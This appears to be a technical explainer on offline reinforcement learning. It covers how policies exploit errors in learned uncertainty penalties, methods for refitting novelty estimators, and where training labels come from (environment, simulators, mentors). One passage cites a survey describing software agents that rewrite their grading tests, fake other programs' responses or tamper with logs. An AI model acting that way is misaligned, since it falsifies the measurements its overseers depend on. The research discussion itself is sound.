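# Retraining uncertainty penalties against the policy that exploits them

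## How a policy exploits a fixed uncertainty penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns from reward which actions to take. At each step the agent is in some state *s* (for a walking robot, its joint angles, speeds and tilt), takes an action *a*, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts that network to increase the return, which is the total reward over time. The states a policy reaches when it runs are its visited states. They shift whenever the policy changes, so data gathered under one policy can poorly represent the states the next one visits.

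Practice on a real robot is slow and sometimes breaks the robot, so engineers train networks to stand in for parts of the world. A dynamics model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and a policy can practise inside it, which researchers call training "in imagination". A critic estimates the total future reward that follows a state and action. A reward model scores qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. Developers train it on judgements, usually people's preferences between two answers. All three tend to be accurate near their training data and much less accurate away from it.

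How much that matters depends on whether the agent can still gather data. In online learning, the agent keeps acting in the real environment. If a model overrates an action, the agent tries it, gets a poor reward, and the next round of training corrects the mistake. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or driving logs, and no contact with the environment before deployment. In *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) attribute the typical offline failure to this missing feedback, because states and actions absent from the data get inflated estimates that aren't corrected until the agent is deployed.

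Online algorithms therefore often add a bonus for uncertain actions, so that the agent explores them. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline algorithms instead subtract a penalty, so that the agent stays where the data support its estimates. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it. (The uncertainty of a fair coin toss is different, because no number of recorded tosses removes it.) A novelty estimator is a learned function that outputs how unfamiliar a state or action is, given the training data. A common way to build one is to train several dynamics models on different resamplings of the dataset and measure how much their predictions disagree.

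### The penalised objective

The standard way to use such an estimator is to change the reward that the policy trains on:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a)

Here u(s,a) is the estimated uncertainty, and λ (lambda) sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of uncertainty. The formula comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), a method for offline learning with a dynamics model, and it carries a guarantee if u meets one condition.

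The derivation starts from the difference between a policy's return inside the model and its true return. This difference is a sum over the steps the policy takes inside the model, where each step contributes the gap between the value of the next state the model predicts and the value of the next state that would really follow. The gap is at most c times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states. If no reward is larger than r_max and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, then c = r_max/(1 − γ). So if u(s,a) is at least as large as that distance at every state and action, and λ = γc, the penalty always covers the error, and the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return. Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the best penalised return has a true return below that of any other policy by at most 2λ times the total uncertainty the other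 policy would encounter inside the model.

u needs to be large enough at every state and action because training compares a huge number of policies, and nobody can tell beforehand which states the selected policy will visit. For one given policy, u would need to be large enough only at the states that policy visits.

No practical estimator has such a guarantee. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any model in their ensemble predicts, state that this choice lacks a theoretical guarantee, and leave the user to choose λ. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020) extended the method to camera images in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* and acknowledged that the required u is not available there either. The penalty still raised the algorithm's score on eleven of twelve benchmark datasets of simulated walking and hopping bodies, in one case from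 9.7 to 63.3 on a scale where 100 is expert level. On the twelfth, it cut the score from 56.0 to 23.7. Scores often varied widely between training runs, so the eleven wins are weaker evidence than the count suggests.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Optimization steers policies toward errors in u, which makes those errors more harmful than if policies encountered them only by chance. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) isolates the reason in a minimal setting with one state, a handful of actions, and a noisy reward for each. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each action, so an action with N records gets an unbiased estimate with variance 1/N. Suppose every action is worth exactly 0 and the learner takes the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is the maximum of several random numbers, so on average it is above 0. With ten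 actions and one record each, it averages about 1.5. When the counts differ, actions with few records are the most likely to produce extreme estimates, because their estimates vary most.

Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation because the same data determine both the estimation errors and the learner's choice. The errors would cancel on average if the learner chose without looking at the estimates, but a learner that maximises them favours actions whose values are overestimated. They prove that a penalty removes this effect if, with high probability, it exceeds the estimation error at all states and actions at once, which is the same kind of condition as before.

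When the penalty is learned rather than guaranteed, the same argument applies to the penalised score. That score is too high wherever the estimated reward is too high and u is too low. Training discards small policy changes that lead into regions of high u, because they lower the score, but reinforces those that lead into regions where the reward estimate is inflated and u is mistakenly low. Gradient ascent on this flawed score is therefore enough to make the policy exploit the errors that u misses, without any intention. Nobody has checked u in those regions, because its designers fitted it on the old data and then froze it.

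*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that prediction error away from the data typically correlates highly with epistemic uncertainty, but that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often degrade performance. Both can be true because the correlation describes states in general, and an optimised policy does not visit a representative sample of them.

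Some errors also do not raise the estimated uncertainty. If a network of the chosen type cannot represent the truth, it will fit the wrong function with confidence, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that pessimism offers no protection then, because the bias does not show up as uncertainty. Similarly, five models in an ensemble with the same architecture and much the same data can make the same mistake, and their agreement then yields a low u.

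### A measured case: the ANYmal robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, measured how the size of λ affects a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D. They trained a dynamics model on recordings of an expert policy that followed velocity commands. The model has a shared recurrent network with five separate prediction heads, and u is the variance among their predictions. On recorded trajectories, u rose and fell closely with the actual prediction error, which is about the strongest evidence of an estimator's reliability available before deployment.

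They then trained policies entirely inside the model at several penalty weights (λ) and tested them on what they call real dynamics, without specifying whether that means the physical robot or a simulator. At λ of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high reward in the model but failed badly in the test, where the robot collided with things, could not keep a stable gait or did not walk at all. At λ = 1.0, the robot walked, and performance in the test matched performance in the model. At 2.0 and above, it stood still or shuffled, since standing still keeps uncertainty low.

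The training settings indicate roughly how extensively the optimiser searches. Li and colleagues ran 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps in each of up to 2,500 iterations, for a total of up to about a billion imagined steps, compared with six million recorded ones.

This is good evidence that a policy exploits a learned model when the penalty is too weak. It is weaker evidence about blind spots, meaning regions where the models are wrong but the penalty is low. At a weight of 0.5, the estimator may well have flagged the bad regions correctly, with a penalty too small to offset the imagined reward. At 1.0, a frozen penalty worked. But choosing 1.0 over 0.5 is hard without a test on real dynamics, because imagined reward looks good for exactly the policies that fail. Li and colleagues had such a test, but a team with only a dataset does not.

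Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) found the same pattern in a second laboratory. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, they used their own data and dynamics model and tested the policies in simulation. Without a penalty, the policy reached a higher imagined reward and visited more uncertain states. The gap between imagined and simulated return shrank as λ rose. They reproduced the method but not the original model, since the checkpoint that Li and colleagues released predicted their data no better than a constant guess.

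### Three options

A toy example makes the blind spot explicit. An agent has three options, and λ is 1.

| Option | Estimated reward | True reward | Penalty u | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: well covered by the data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B: a blind spot | 3.0 | −5 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| C: unseen but good | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The policy picks B, which has a score of 2.8 but a true reward of −5. The penalty on B would have to be at least 8 for its score to be a lower bound on its true reward. A's score is a tight lower bound, and C's is a very loose one.

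Raising λ puts A ahead of B only once λ passes 20, and only because B's penalty happens to be larger than A's. If B's penalty were 0.05, B would win at every λ, and its margin would grow with λ. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue more generally that tuning λ doesn't help when an estimator understates uncertainty, because a very large λ makes the policy minimize u and a very small one makes it maximize estimated reward. They prefer to let the policy fall back on the behaviour that produced the data, which is safe if that behaviour was reasonable but gives up on finding anything much better.

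Option C is a different problem because its penalty is justified, as the data contain little about C. With λ still at 1, an accurate penalty of 8 on B would lead the policy to choose A for a reward of 1.0 and miss the 2.5 from C. Lowering λ to between about 0.18 and 0.42 would make C the winner, but a weight that small gives up the lower bound on reward (at 0.3, B scores 0.6 against a true −5). It would also take new information about C, beyond the old data, to establish that C is worth the risk.

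### The worst case as an opponent

Another way to be cautious is to drop the single best-fitting model and consider every model that the data leave plausible. A maximin problem asks for the policy whose worst result over that set is best:

max over policies π of [ min over plausible models m of J(π, m) ]

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the plausible set as all models whose predictions, averaged over the dataset, stay within a fixed distance of the best-fitting model's. Suppose the plausible models put A's reward no lower than 0.9, B's no lower than −5 and C's no lower than −0.5. The maximin choice is then A. The penalised objective is a relative of this problem: *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit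 Conservatism* (2025) derives the uncertainty penalty as a softened form of such a worst case.

The worst case depends on which models are in the set. If every plausible model rates B at 3.0, the worst case for B is also 3.0, and the policy makes the same mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee under the assumption that the true dynamics lie inside the set with high probability.

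A maximin problem can also be read as a leader-follower game, in which one player commits first, anticipating the other's best response. This is also called a Stackelberg game, after the economist who described it in 1934. Chen and colleagues make the policy the leader and the dynamics model the follower. If the policy commits to B, the follower responds with the plausible model in which B is worth −5, so a policy that anticipates this response commits to A. The players' objectives need not be directly opposed. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives each player its own loss to minimise and works out versions in which either the policy or the model leads.

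Two countermeasures abandon the frozen penalty. The first is refitting, which means running the current policy, adding the states it visits to the training data, and retraining the novelty estimator so that u may rise at B. The second is adversarial co-training, in which a dynamics model, critic or reward model trains to lower the policy's score, within limits set by the data, while the policy trains to raise it. Refitting is difficult when the policy has reached B only inside a model, because the estimator needs a training target for every state it learns from and nobody has yet measured what happens at B.

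## Three ways to refit a novelty estimator on visited states

"Refitting on visited states" can mean three operations. Suppose a policy training inside a dynamics model keeps reaching a state s that the dataset lacks. An engineer can add s to the estimator's training data as known, which lowers the penalty at s, or as unknown, which raises it. The engineer can also add s with a true label, such as the measured next state or a competent human rating. The prediction at s then moves toward the true value, and the penalty falls because evidence now supports the prediction.

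Adding s as known or as unknown requires only the state itself. The training target is then a pseudo-label, which comes from an assumption or a model instead of a measurement. Adding s as known is the riskiest of the three, because many common estimators do it by default with any new data point. It can erase the penalty on a blind spot without anyone having learned more about that spot.

### Random network distillation as an exploration bonus

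Random network distillation shows this default in its plainest form. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set up two networks. One has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor, trains to reproduce the random network's output on the states the agent has collected. The novelty of a state is the squared difference between the two:

u(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

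Here f is the random network and f̂ is the predictor. The random network maps each state s to an arbitrary but fixed output f(s). The predictor tends to match this output only on states like those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state.

The formula contains no reward or next state, so each training step on s pushes u(s) towards zero, whether the robot walked on from s or fell over there. Because networks generalise, the error usually falls at similar states too. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using a training set of zeros and a varying share of one other digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor trained on, the lower its error on new ones, so u behaves roughly like an inverse count of visits.

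This is the right behaviour for exploration. The agent adds u to its reward, and this bonus should vanish once a state is familiar. The bonus does not need to depend on the outcome of a visit, because the critic already learns from the real reward and next state each time.

Leaving it out even helps, because if the bonus were the error in predicting the next observation, a television showing static could keep the agent watching forever, since static never becomes predictable. The random network's output is a fixed function of the state, so the predictor can always learn it. With this bonus, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart.

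When u is added as a bonus instead of subtracted, the three options from the previous section score 4.5 (C), 3.2 (B) and 1.1 (A). An online agent tries C, receives 2.5 and refits the estimator so that C counts as known. B now has the highest score, 3.2, so the agent tries it, receives −5 and corrects the estimate. From then on, after one bad trial, it chooses C, the best of the three options.

### The same error as a penalty

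*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) proposed reversing the sign of an exploration bonus to turn it into an offline penalty, which in principle works for any such bonus. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) does this with several random networks instead of one, so that equally familiar states get more similar scores.

In the 2021 experiments, random network distillation did not separate the dataset's actions from other actions well enough on continuous control tasks, so the paper used another bonus instead. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), and their version distinguished the dataset's actions from random and perturbed ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained critics did. The only discrepancy they found in the earlier code was a predictor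 two layers smaller than the random network. They could not tell whether this caused the earlier failure, because the earlier work did not list its final settings.

Detecting novelty well was not enough, because the policy also had to be able to lower the penalty. When Nikulin and colleagues removed the critic, the policy had little to do except lower the penalty, but it still failed with most designs of the random network. Changing how the random network combines state and action solved the problem. On standard simulated walking and hopping tasks, the resulting method scored about the same as EDAC, an ensemble method that can need up to 50 critics.

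Nikulin and colleagues train the predictor on the dataset, then freeze both networks while the policy learns. If the predictor kept training on the policy's own actions, u would shrink wherever the policy went, and the penalty would no longer discourage actions outside the dataset.

A frozen penalty keeps its initial blind spots, though, and Nikulin and colleagues found one way they arise. When the predictor was larger than the random network, it sometimes matched the random network's output on unfamiliar inputs as well. Burda and colleagues had considered this possibility and set it aside because of the digit experiment, but it does sometimes happen on inputs such as joint angles and speeds.

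### Gaussian process variance does not depend on the targets

It is tempting to blame the random network, whose output has nothing to do with the task. But the Gaussian process, a standard tool for principled uncertainty estimates, has the same property. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A kernel k(x,x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together, usually more strongly the closer the inputs are. After observations at n inputs, the variance at a test input x\* is

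V[f(x\*)] = k(x\*,x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

K holds the covariances among the n training inputs, k\* holds those between x\* and the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the observations reduce it.

The observed targets y appear in the prediction, k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y, but not in the variance. Rasmussen and Williams note this property of the Gaussian distribution in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006).

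With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, a single visit to x\* reduces the variance there to 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.0099. At a neighbouring input whose covariance with x\* is 0.9, the variance falls to about 0.2.

Now let x\* be option B, whose true value is −5, and let the target be the reward model's own estimate of 3.0. With a prior mean of zero, the process predicts 2.97 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the true value is about 80 standard deviations away. The variance would be exactly the same if the target were a measured value of −5.

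The formula takes the kernel and the noise level as given, but practitioners usually fit both to the targets, so false targets can still change the variance indirectly. This indirect effect offers little protection, because targets from a smooth model are themselves smooth, and fitting the kernel to them may well make the function look easier to predict than it is.

Designers of experiments use the same property deliberately. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, consider a laboratory that must choose a batch of experiments before any results come back. After each choice, their algorithm shrinks the variance there as if the experiment had already been done, but leaves the predicted mean unchanged. This spreads the batch out, so that it doesn't consist of near-copies of one experiment.

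Desautels and colleagues call this "overconfident" and widen the confidence intervals to compensate. The factor they need is at most exp(I), where I is the information that the pending results would supply. For the single visit above, exp(I) is about 10. The standard deviation had shrunk by the same factor, so the correction cancels all the confidence that the imaginary result had added. *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (2020) similarly notes that with invented feedback, the algorithm's upper confidence bound may stop being valid.

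The laboratory can stop pretending when its results arrive at the end of the batch, but a policy that visits B only in imagination never gets any results.

### Ensembles that learn from their own predictions

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that ensembles and random network distillation are equivalent for infinitely wide networks, although ensembles look safer because their members train on the task itself and can disagree. If all the networks share one architecture, the expected error in random network distillation equals, up to a constant factor, the variance across an ensemble whose members differ only in their random starting weights. The formula for that variance again contains the training inputs but no targets. It is an open question how far this holds for networks of ordinary width,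 but in a small experiment with ten training points, the gap between the two shrank as the networks widened.

Suppose an engineer refits five models on B and trains them all on the same target, their average prediction of 3.0. Once the models fit this target, their predictions agree and u at B falls. If each model instead trained on its own earlier prediction, the disagreement would stay roughly the same, which would do no harm but add no knowledge.

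Low disagreement mainly indicates that an input is close to the training inputs. It is evidence of a small error only if the targets at those inputs were true, but in that case it is useful evidence. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble from the same line of robot models as the ANYmal study and found a pooled correlation of 0.605 between disagreement and prediction error. Within a single imagined run, with the number of steps into the run held constant, the correlation was 0.419. So disagreement is better at identifying runs with large errors than at identifying where in a run the large errors occur.

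Ensembles of critics have a version of this problem even without refitting, because a critic's target always includes a model's estimate of the next state's value, added to the recorded reward. Many offline methods give every critic the same cautious target, such as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that this shared target can turn the penalty into a bonus.

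When each critic uses its own estimate of the next state, uncertainty about later states carries back into the critics' disagreement about earlier ones. The algorithm takes the standard deviation at the end, so the result cannot be negative. With a shared target, it takes the standard deviation first and then passes it back through weights that may be negative, so the total can have the wrong sign.

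Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 random toy problems, and in 221 of them at least one state-action pair received a bonus when it should have received a penalty. They also compared shared cautious targets with separate targets, two designs whose implementations differ by two lines of code. The test used mazes that a simulated four-legged robot must cross, with recordings of it running along arbitrary paths as data. The shared targets failed completely, while separate targets with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4 on two datasets from the largest maze. The shared targets still contained recorded rewards, which are not available for a state visited only in imagination.

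Agreement can also become a poor guide to truth in language models, although there it is rewarded rather than penalized. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training without answer keys, where a model answers the same mathematics problem several times and earns reward for matching its own majority answer. Accuracy often rose at first and then fell sharply, and the models ended up giving the same final answer to entire batches of different problems.

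Early in training, one seven-billion-parameter model's average score over nine benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 41.4, compared with 43.9 for training on true answers. But for methods that later collapsed, Ye and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, and choosing that checkpoint requires true answers.

### The refits applied to the three options

In the toy example, λ is 1 and the policy has settled on B. The table shows the effect of each refit at B, assuming for simplicity that A and C keep their scores of 0.9 and −0.5.

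| Refit at B | Estimated reward of B | Penalty on B | Score of B | Policy's choice | True reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | B | −5 |
| As known | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | B | −5 |
| As unknown | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | A | 1.0 |
| With a true label | −5 | 0 | −5 | A | 1.0 |

Refitting as known makes matters slightly worse, since B's lead over A grows from 1.9 to 2.1.

Refitting as unknown moves the policy to A, as would any penalty on B above 2.1. The penalty of 4.0 is still too small to make B's score a lower bound on its true reward, which would take a penalty of 8. The refit also leaves B's estimated reward at 3.0, so if someone later lowers λ to 0.5, B scores 1.0 against 0.95 for A, and the policy goes back to B. After a refit with the true label, lowering λ never brings the policy back to B.

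Suppose instead that B's true reward had been 3.0. The estimates, penalties and scores in the "as known" and "as unknown" rows would stay the same, because neither refit uses the outcome. After the "as unknown" refit, the policy would still choose A and give up a reward of 2.0, whereas a true label would have kept it at B.

C's score stays at −0.5 throughout because the policy never goes there, so C never enters the refitting data, and a measurement at B provides little information about it. Repeatedly refitting visited states as unknown could even push the policy to C by penalizing the alternatives. The policy now visits A, and if the engineer also labels A as unknown and its penalty rises above 1.5, C will have the highest score even though nothing new has been learned about it. The estimator therefore has to keep training on the dataset's own states as known during refitting, as classifiers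 that separate the dataset's samples from the policy's do.

### Can an estimator learn novelty without labels?

An estimator that trains once on a fixed dataset can learn novelty without labels, because novelty means distance from the data and the data are all available. Random network distillation works this way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also used a label-free estimator, an ensemble whose members learn to predict random functions. They divided its output by the square root of the action's estimated probability under the recorded behaviour, so that rare actions count as more uncertain. Nikulin and colleagues showed on benchmarks that a policy trained with this kind of penalty can be competitive.

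The argument fails at the refit. The estimator gives B a penalty of 0.2, but the input is the same whether B is worth −5 or 3.0, so it can't determine whether the penalty should go up or down. A refit without labels has to follow a blanket rule, and the cautious rule is to treat whatever attracts the policy as suspect until someone has checked it. This is reasonable when a bad action does far more harm than a missed opportunity, but the rule only reflects how much risk to accept and adds no information about B.

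*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) describes a method close to this rule. It takes the points that a classifier has probably got wrong and gives each a pseudo-label that differs from the classifier's answer. An ensemble trained on these pseudo-labels tends to disagree with the classifier at those points. The pseudo-labels need not be correct, since disagreement is the goal. However, the method needs a way to identify likely errors, and in a blind spot the usual warning is by definition missing.

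In *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations*, Modhe, Gao and colleagues (2023) make the critic conservative instead. They shift recorded states in the directions that raise or lower estimated value fastest. They keep the shifted states whose ensemble disagreement falls within the middle half of the range for recorded states, and start imagined runs from them. Training then lowers the critic's values for the policy's actions in those runs. This improved scores on several benchmark tasks and lowered the value estimates overall. But the rewards and next states in those runs come from the learned model, and a state where the model is wrong but ensemble disagreement is moderate would pass the filter.

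*DEUP* (2021), short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, uses labels by contrast. It trains a second model to predict the first model's error from errors observed on points outside the training data, then subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise. At B, the first model predicted 3.0 and the measured value was −5, so the error is 8, the size of the penalty that B should have had. This method also covers errors that all members of an ensemble share because they are too simple to represent the truth, which ensemble disagreement can miss.

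With a fixed dataset, however, the observed errors come from a held-out validation set. If that set was taken from the same recordings, it is unlikely to contain anything like B, so the error predictor has to extrapolate there, just as the reward model does.

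## Where the labels for visited states come from

To refit an estimator at B, an engineer needs a training target there. These targets come from six kinds of sources, which differ in what they measure, what they cost and how easily the policy can influence the result.

| Supplier | What it measures | Main cost | How it errs | How the policy can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | The next state and reward | Time, wear, accidents | Noise, too few samples of rare harm | Chooses which states get measured, may tamper with the measurement |
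| Trusted simulator | A simulated next state and reward | Building it, computing time | Differs from reality | Can exploit its bugs |
| Human or mentor | A rating, or the action the mentor would take | Attention | Poor judgement in unfamiliar states | Can please a rater with style |
| Stronger model or automatic checker | A rating, or pass or fail | Computing time | Biases, narrow tests | Can write for the judge or game the test |
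| Membership label | Whether a sample came from the dataset or the policy | Almost nothing | Contains nothing about the outcome | Can imitate the dataset |
| Pseudo-label | Nothing | Almost nothing | Repeats the errors of the model or assumption behind it | Chooses the inputs |

### Running the policy in the real environment

When the policy runs in the real environment, sensors record the next state and reward for each action it chooses. These records also show how other people and machines react to this policy, which data from an earlier policy can't show.

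However, each measurement is a single draw. Without prior knowledge of an action's crash rate, it takes about 300 crash-free trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that the agent never observes its probability of avoiding a catastrophe, because in reality one only finds out whether a catastrophe happened.

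An agent has to enter a dangerous state to measure it. In the toy example, the agent loses 5 points when it visits B to get a label, which is a small loss if it gets many more turns, but a car or a surgical robot may not get another turn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. Most theoretical guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can make up for any error later, or that someone periodically resets it.

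A software agent may be able to change the system that measures it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade them, fake the responses of other programs or tamper with logs. A label from such a run is false even though it comes from a real measurement.

### States that exist only inside a learned model

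In an imagined run, the dynamics model computes each state from the one before, so errors accumulate. Imagined runs in the ANYmal study last 100 steps. By the end, a robot's foot may be below the floor, or its joints may have a combination of angles and speeds that no real robot could have. Such a state has no true next state, so nobody can supply a true label for it.

Other imagined states are physically possible, but experimenters cannot produce them on demand. An engineer cannot place a walking robot in mid-stride with every joint at a specified angle and speed, and a doctor cannot return a patient to last week's condition to try a different drug. The engineer can run the policy from an ordinary starting position, but after the model's first wrong prediction, the real run visits different states from the imagined one.

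A real run of the policy can provide enough labels even if it never reaches the states the model imagined. Suppose the model predicts that leaning far forward leads to a fast gait, and the policy has learned to lean, but the real robot falls when it does. The run can't label the imagined gait, but it does label the lean, where the prediction first failed. Once the model predicts the fall, leaning is no longer rewarded, and the imagined states that followed it drop out of training.

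Reward models for language models largely avoid this difficulty because the visited state is a text, consisting of a prompt and an answer, and anyone who has the text can rate exactly what the policy produced. The difficulty returns when a language model acts as an agent that edits files or sends messages, since the outcome then depends on more than the text.

### Simulators

A simulator can often start from any physically valid state, and a simulated crash harms nobody. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, used a simulator to train a vehicle to drive around a pedestrian. An ensemble of five recurrent networks predicts the probability of a collision for each of eleven short candidate movements. The controller picks the movement with the lowest weighted sum of predicted collision probability, variance among the predictions and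 time to the goal.

At the end of each episode, the simulator reports whether a collision occurred. The algorithm attaches this label to everything the vehicle observed and did in the episode. After several episodes, the algorithm trains the ensemble on random subsets of all the experience collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Lütjens and colleagues argue that labels gathered without running the policy, as in earlier work on static obstacles, would not work here because pedestrians react to the vehicle.

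Since crashes do no harm, the policy can seek out uncertainty early in training. The weight on the variance starts at −50,000, which rewards exploration. It then rises steadily to 200, which penalizes uncertainty. Training took 20 minutes on a small cloud computer.

The labels' accuracy depends on the simulated pedestrians, who followed a cooperative rule for avoiding collisions during training. The labels may be wrong for a pedestrian who does not give way. Refitting the estimator on them would then make it more confident about a real situation that looks like the simulated one but ends differently.

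### Asking a mentor

A mentor usually supplies the action they would take rather than a value. If the mentor points to A when the agent is at B, the agent avoids losing 5 points but never learns what B is worth. The agent can therefore get a useful label for a dangerous action without taking it.

The standard algorithm of this kind, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action at every state the learner visits. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that when the expert is a human driver, constant labelling is exhausting and the labels are poor, because people steer badly when the car does not respond to them.

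Their alternative, SafeDAgger, adds a safety network that predicts, without asking the expert, whether the learner's steering would differ too much from the expert's. With π(s) as the learner's steering and π\*(s) as the expert's, the network predicts whether

‖π(s) − π\*(s)‖² > τ

where the threshold τ is 0.0025, chosen so that roughly 20% of the initial examples counted as unsafe. If the network predicts a larger difference, the expert takes over. Only these states enter the training set, with the expert's action as the label, and then both networks train again.

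Zhang and Cho tested this in a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. Before any queries, the learner drove perfectly if the safety network could hand control to the expert, which it did 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of queries, the learner drove perfectly alone, and it improved faster than with DAgger for the same number of training examples. But the expert was a program with access to the true positions of all cars, so the experiment tests the query rule but not the effect of poor human labels.

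Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use a different rule. The robot asks for help if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, π(s)) > β

Novelty is the variance among the actions that an ensemble of policies would choose. Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability, discounted for delay, that the robot will complete the task from its current state. It covers familiar states where a small error can cause failure, such as when a robot is threading a ring over a peg. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near its training data, so novelty triggers a query everywhere else. The user sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of previously visited states exceed each one.

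In simulation, the resulting policy succeeded on the ring-and-peg task in 73 of 100 trials without help and in all 20 trials with help available. When a human decided when to step in during training, the policy succeeded in 57 of 100 trials without help. Removing either trigger reduced the number of unaided successes from 73 to 49. SafeDAgger had worked on the racetrack but succeeded in only 24 trials here, the same as imitation with no queries.

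The gap between 73 and 57 comes partly from how many labels each method collected. In successful training episodes, ThriftyDAgger used an average of 43.6 human actions, compared with 20.3 when the human decided when to step in. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the numbers were closer, at 15.2 and 13.9. There, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 trials and the human-timed method in 10, a difference too small to be strong evidence that either method is better.

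Mentors are also least reliable in the states where the robot most needs their help. Hoque and colleagues note that a mentor may struggle to judge the right action without controlling the robot when it reaches states the mentor would never have entered. This is why their robot hands over control for a stretch instead of requesting single labels.

### A guarantee for asking for help

Neither of these query rules comes with a proof that it prevents disasters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give such a proof for a simpler setting. At each step the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff μ(x,y) is the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs over T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on all of them. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus its own. The goal is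 for both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

The paper's first theorem shows that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm whose share of queries approaches zero, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into more sections than the agent has queries, and the safe action in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

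The guarantee therefore needs the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows, and that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. It also needs what the paper calls local generalization:

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π_m is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. The inequality means that copying the mentor's action from a similar input x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the inputs.

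The algorithm asks the mentor for help in two cases. It asks at random, with a fixed probability, to learn which policy in the class the mentor follows, and this limits the number of mistakes. It also limits how bad each mistake can be by asking whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor, when asked, took the action the agent is about to take.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents whose actions change their later situation, with no resets. The agent's average reward over time approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it queries the mentor still approaches zero. Convergence is extremely slow. The probability of a random query is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. With ten dimensions, the agent asks at random on 53% of steps when T is a million, and on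 10% when T is 10²². Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The paper does prove that, under its assumptions, an agent can learn safely and eventually stop relying on help.

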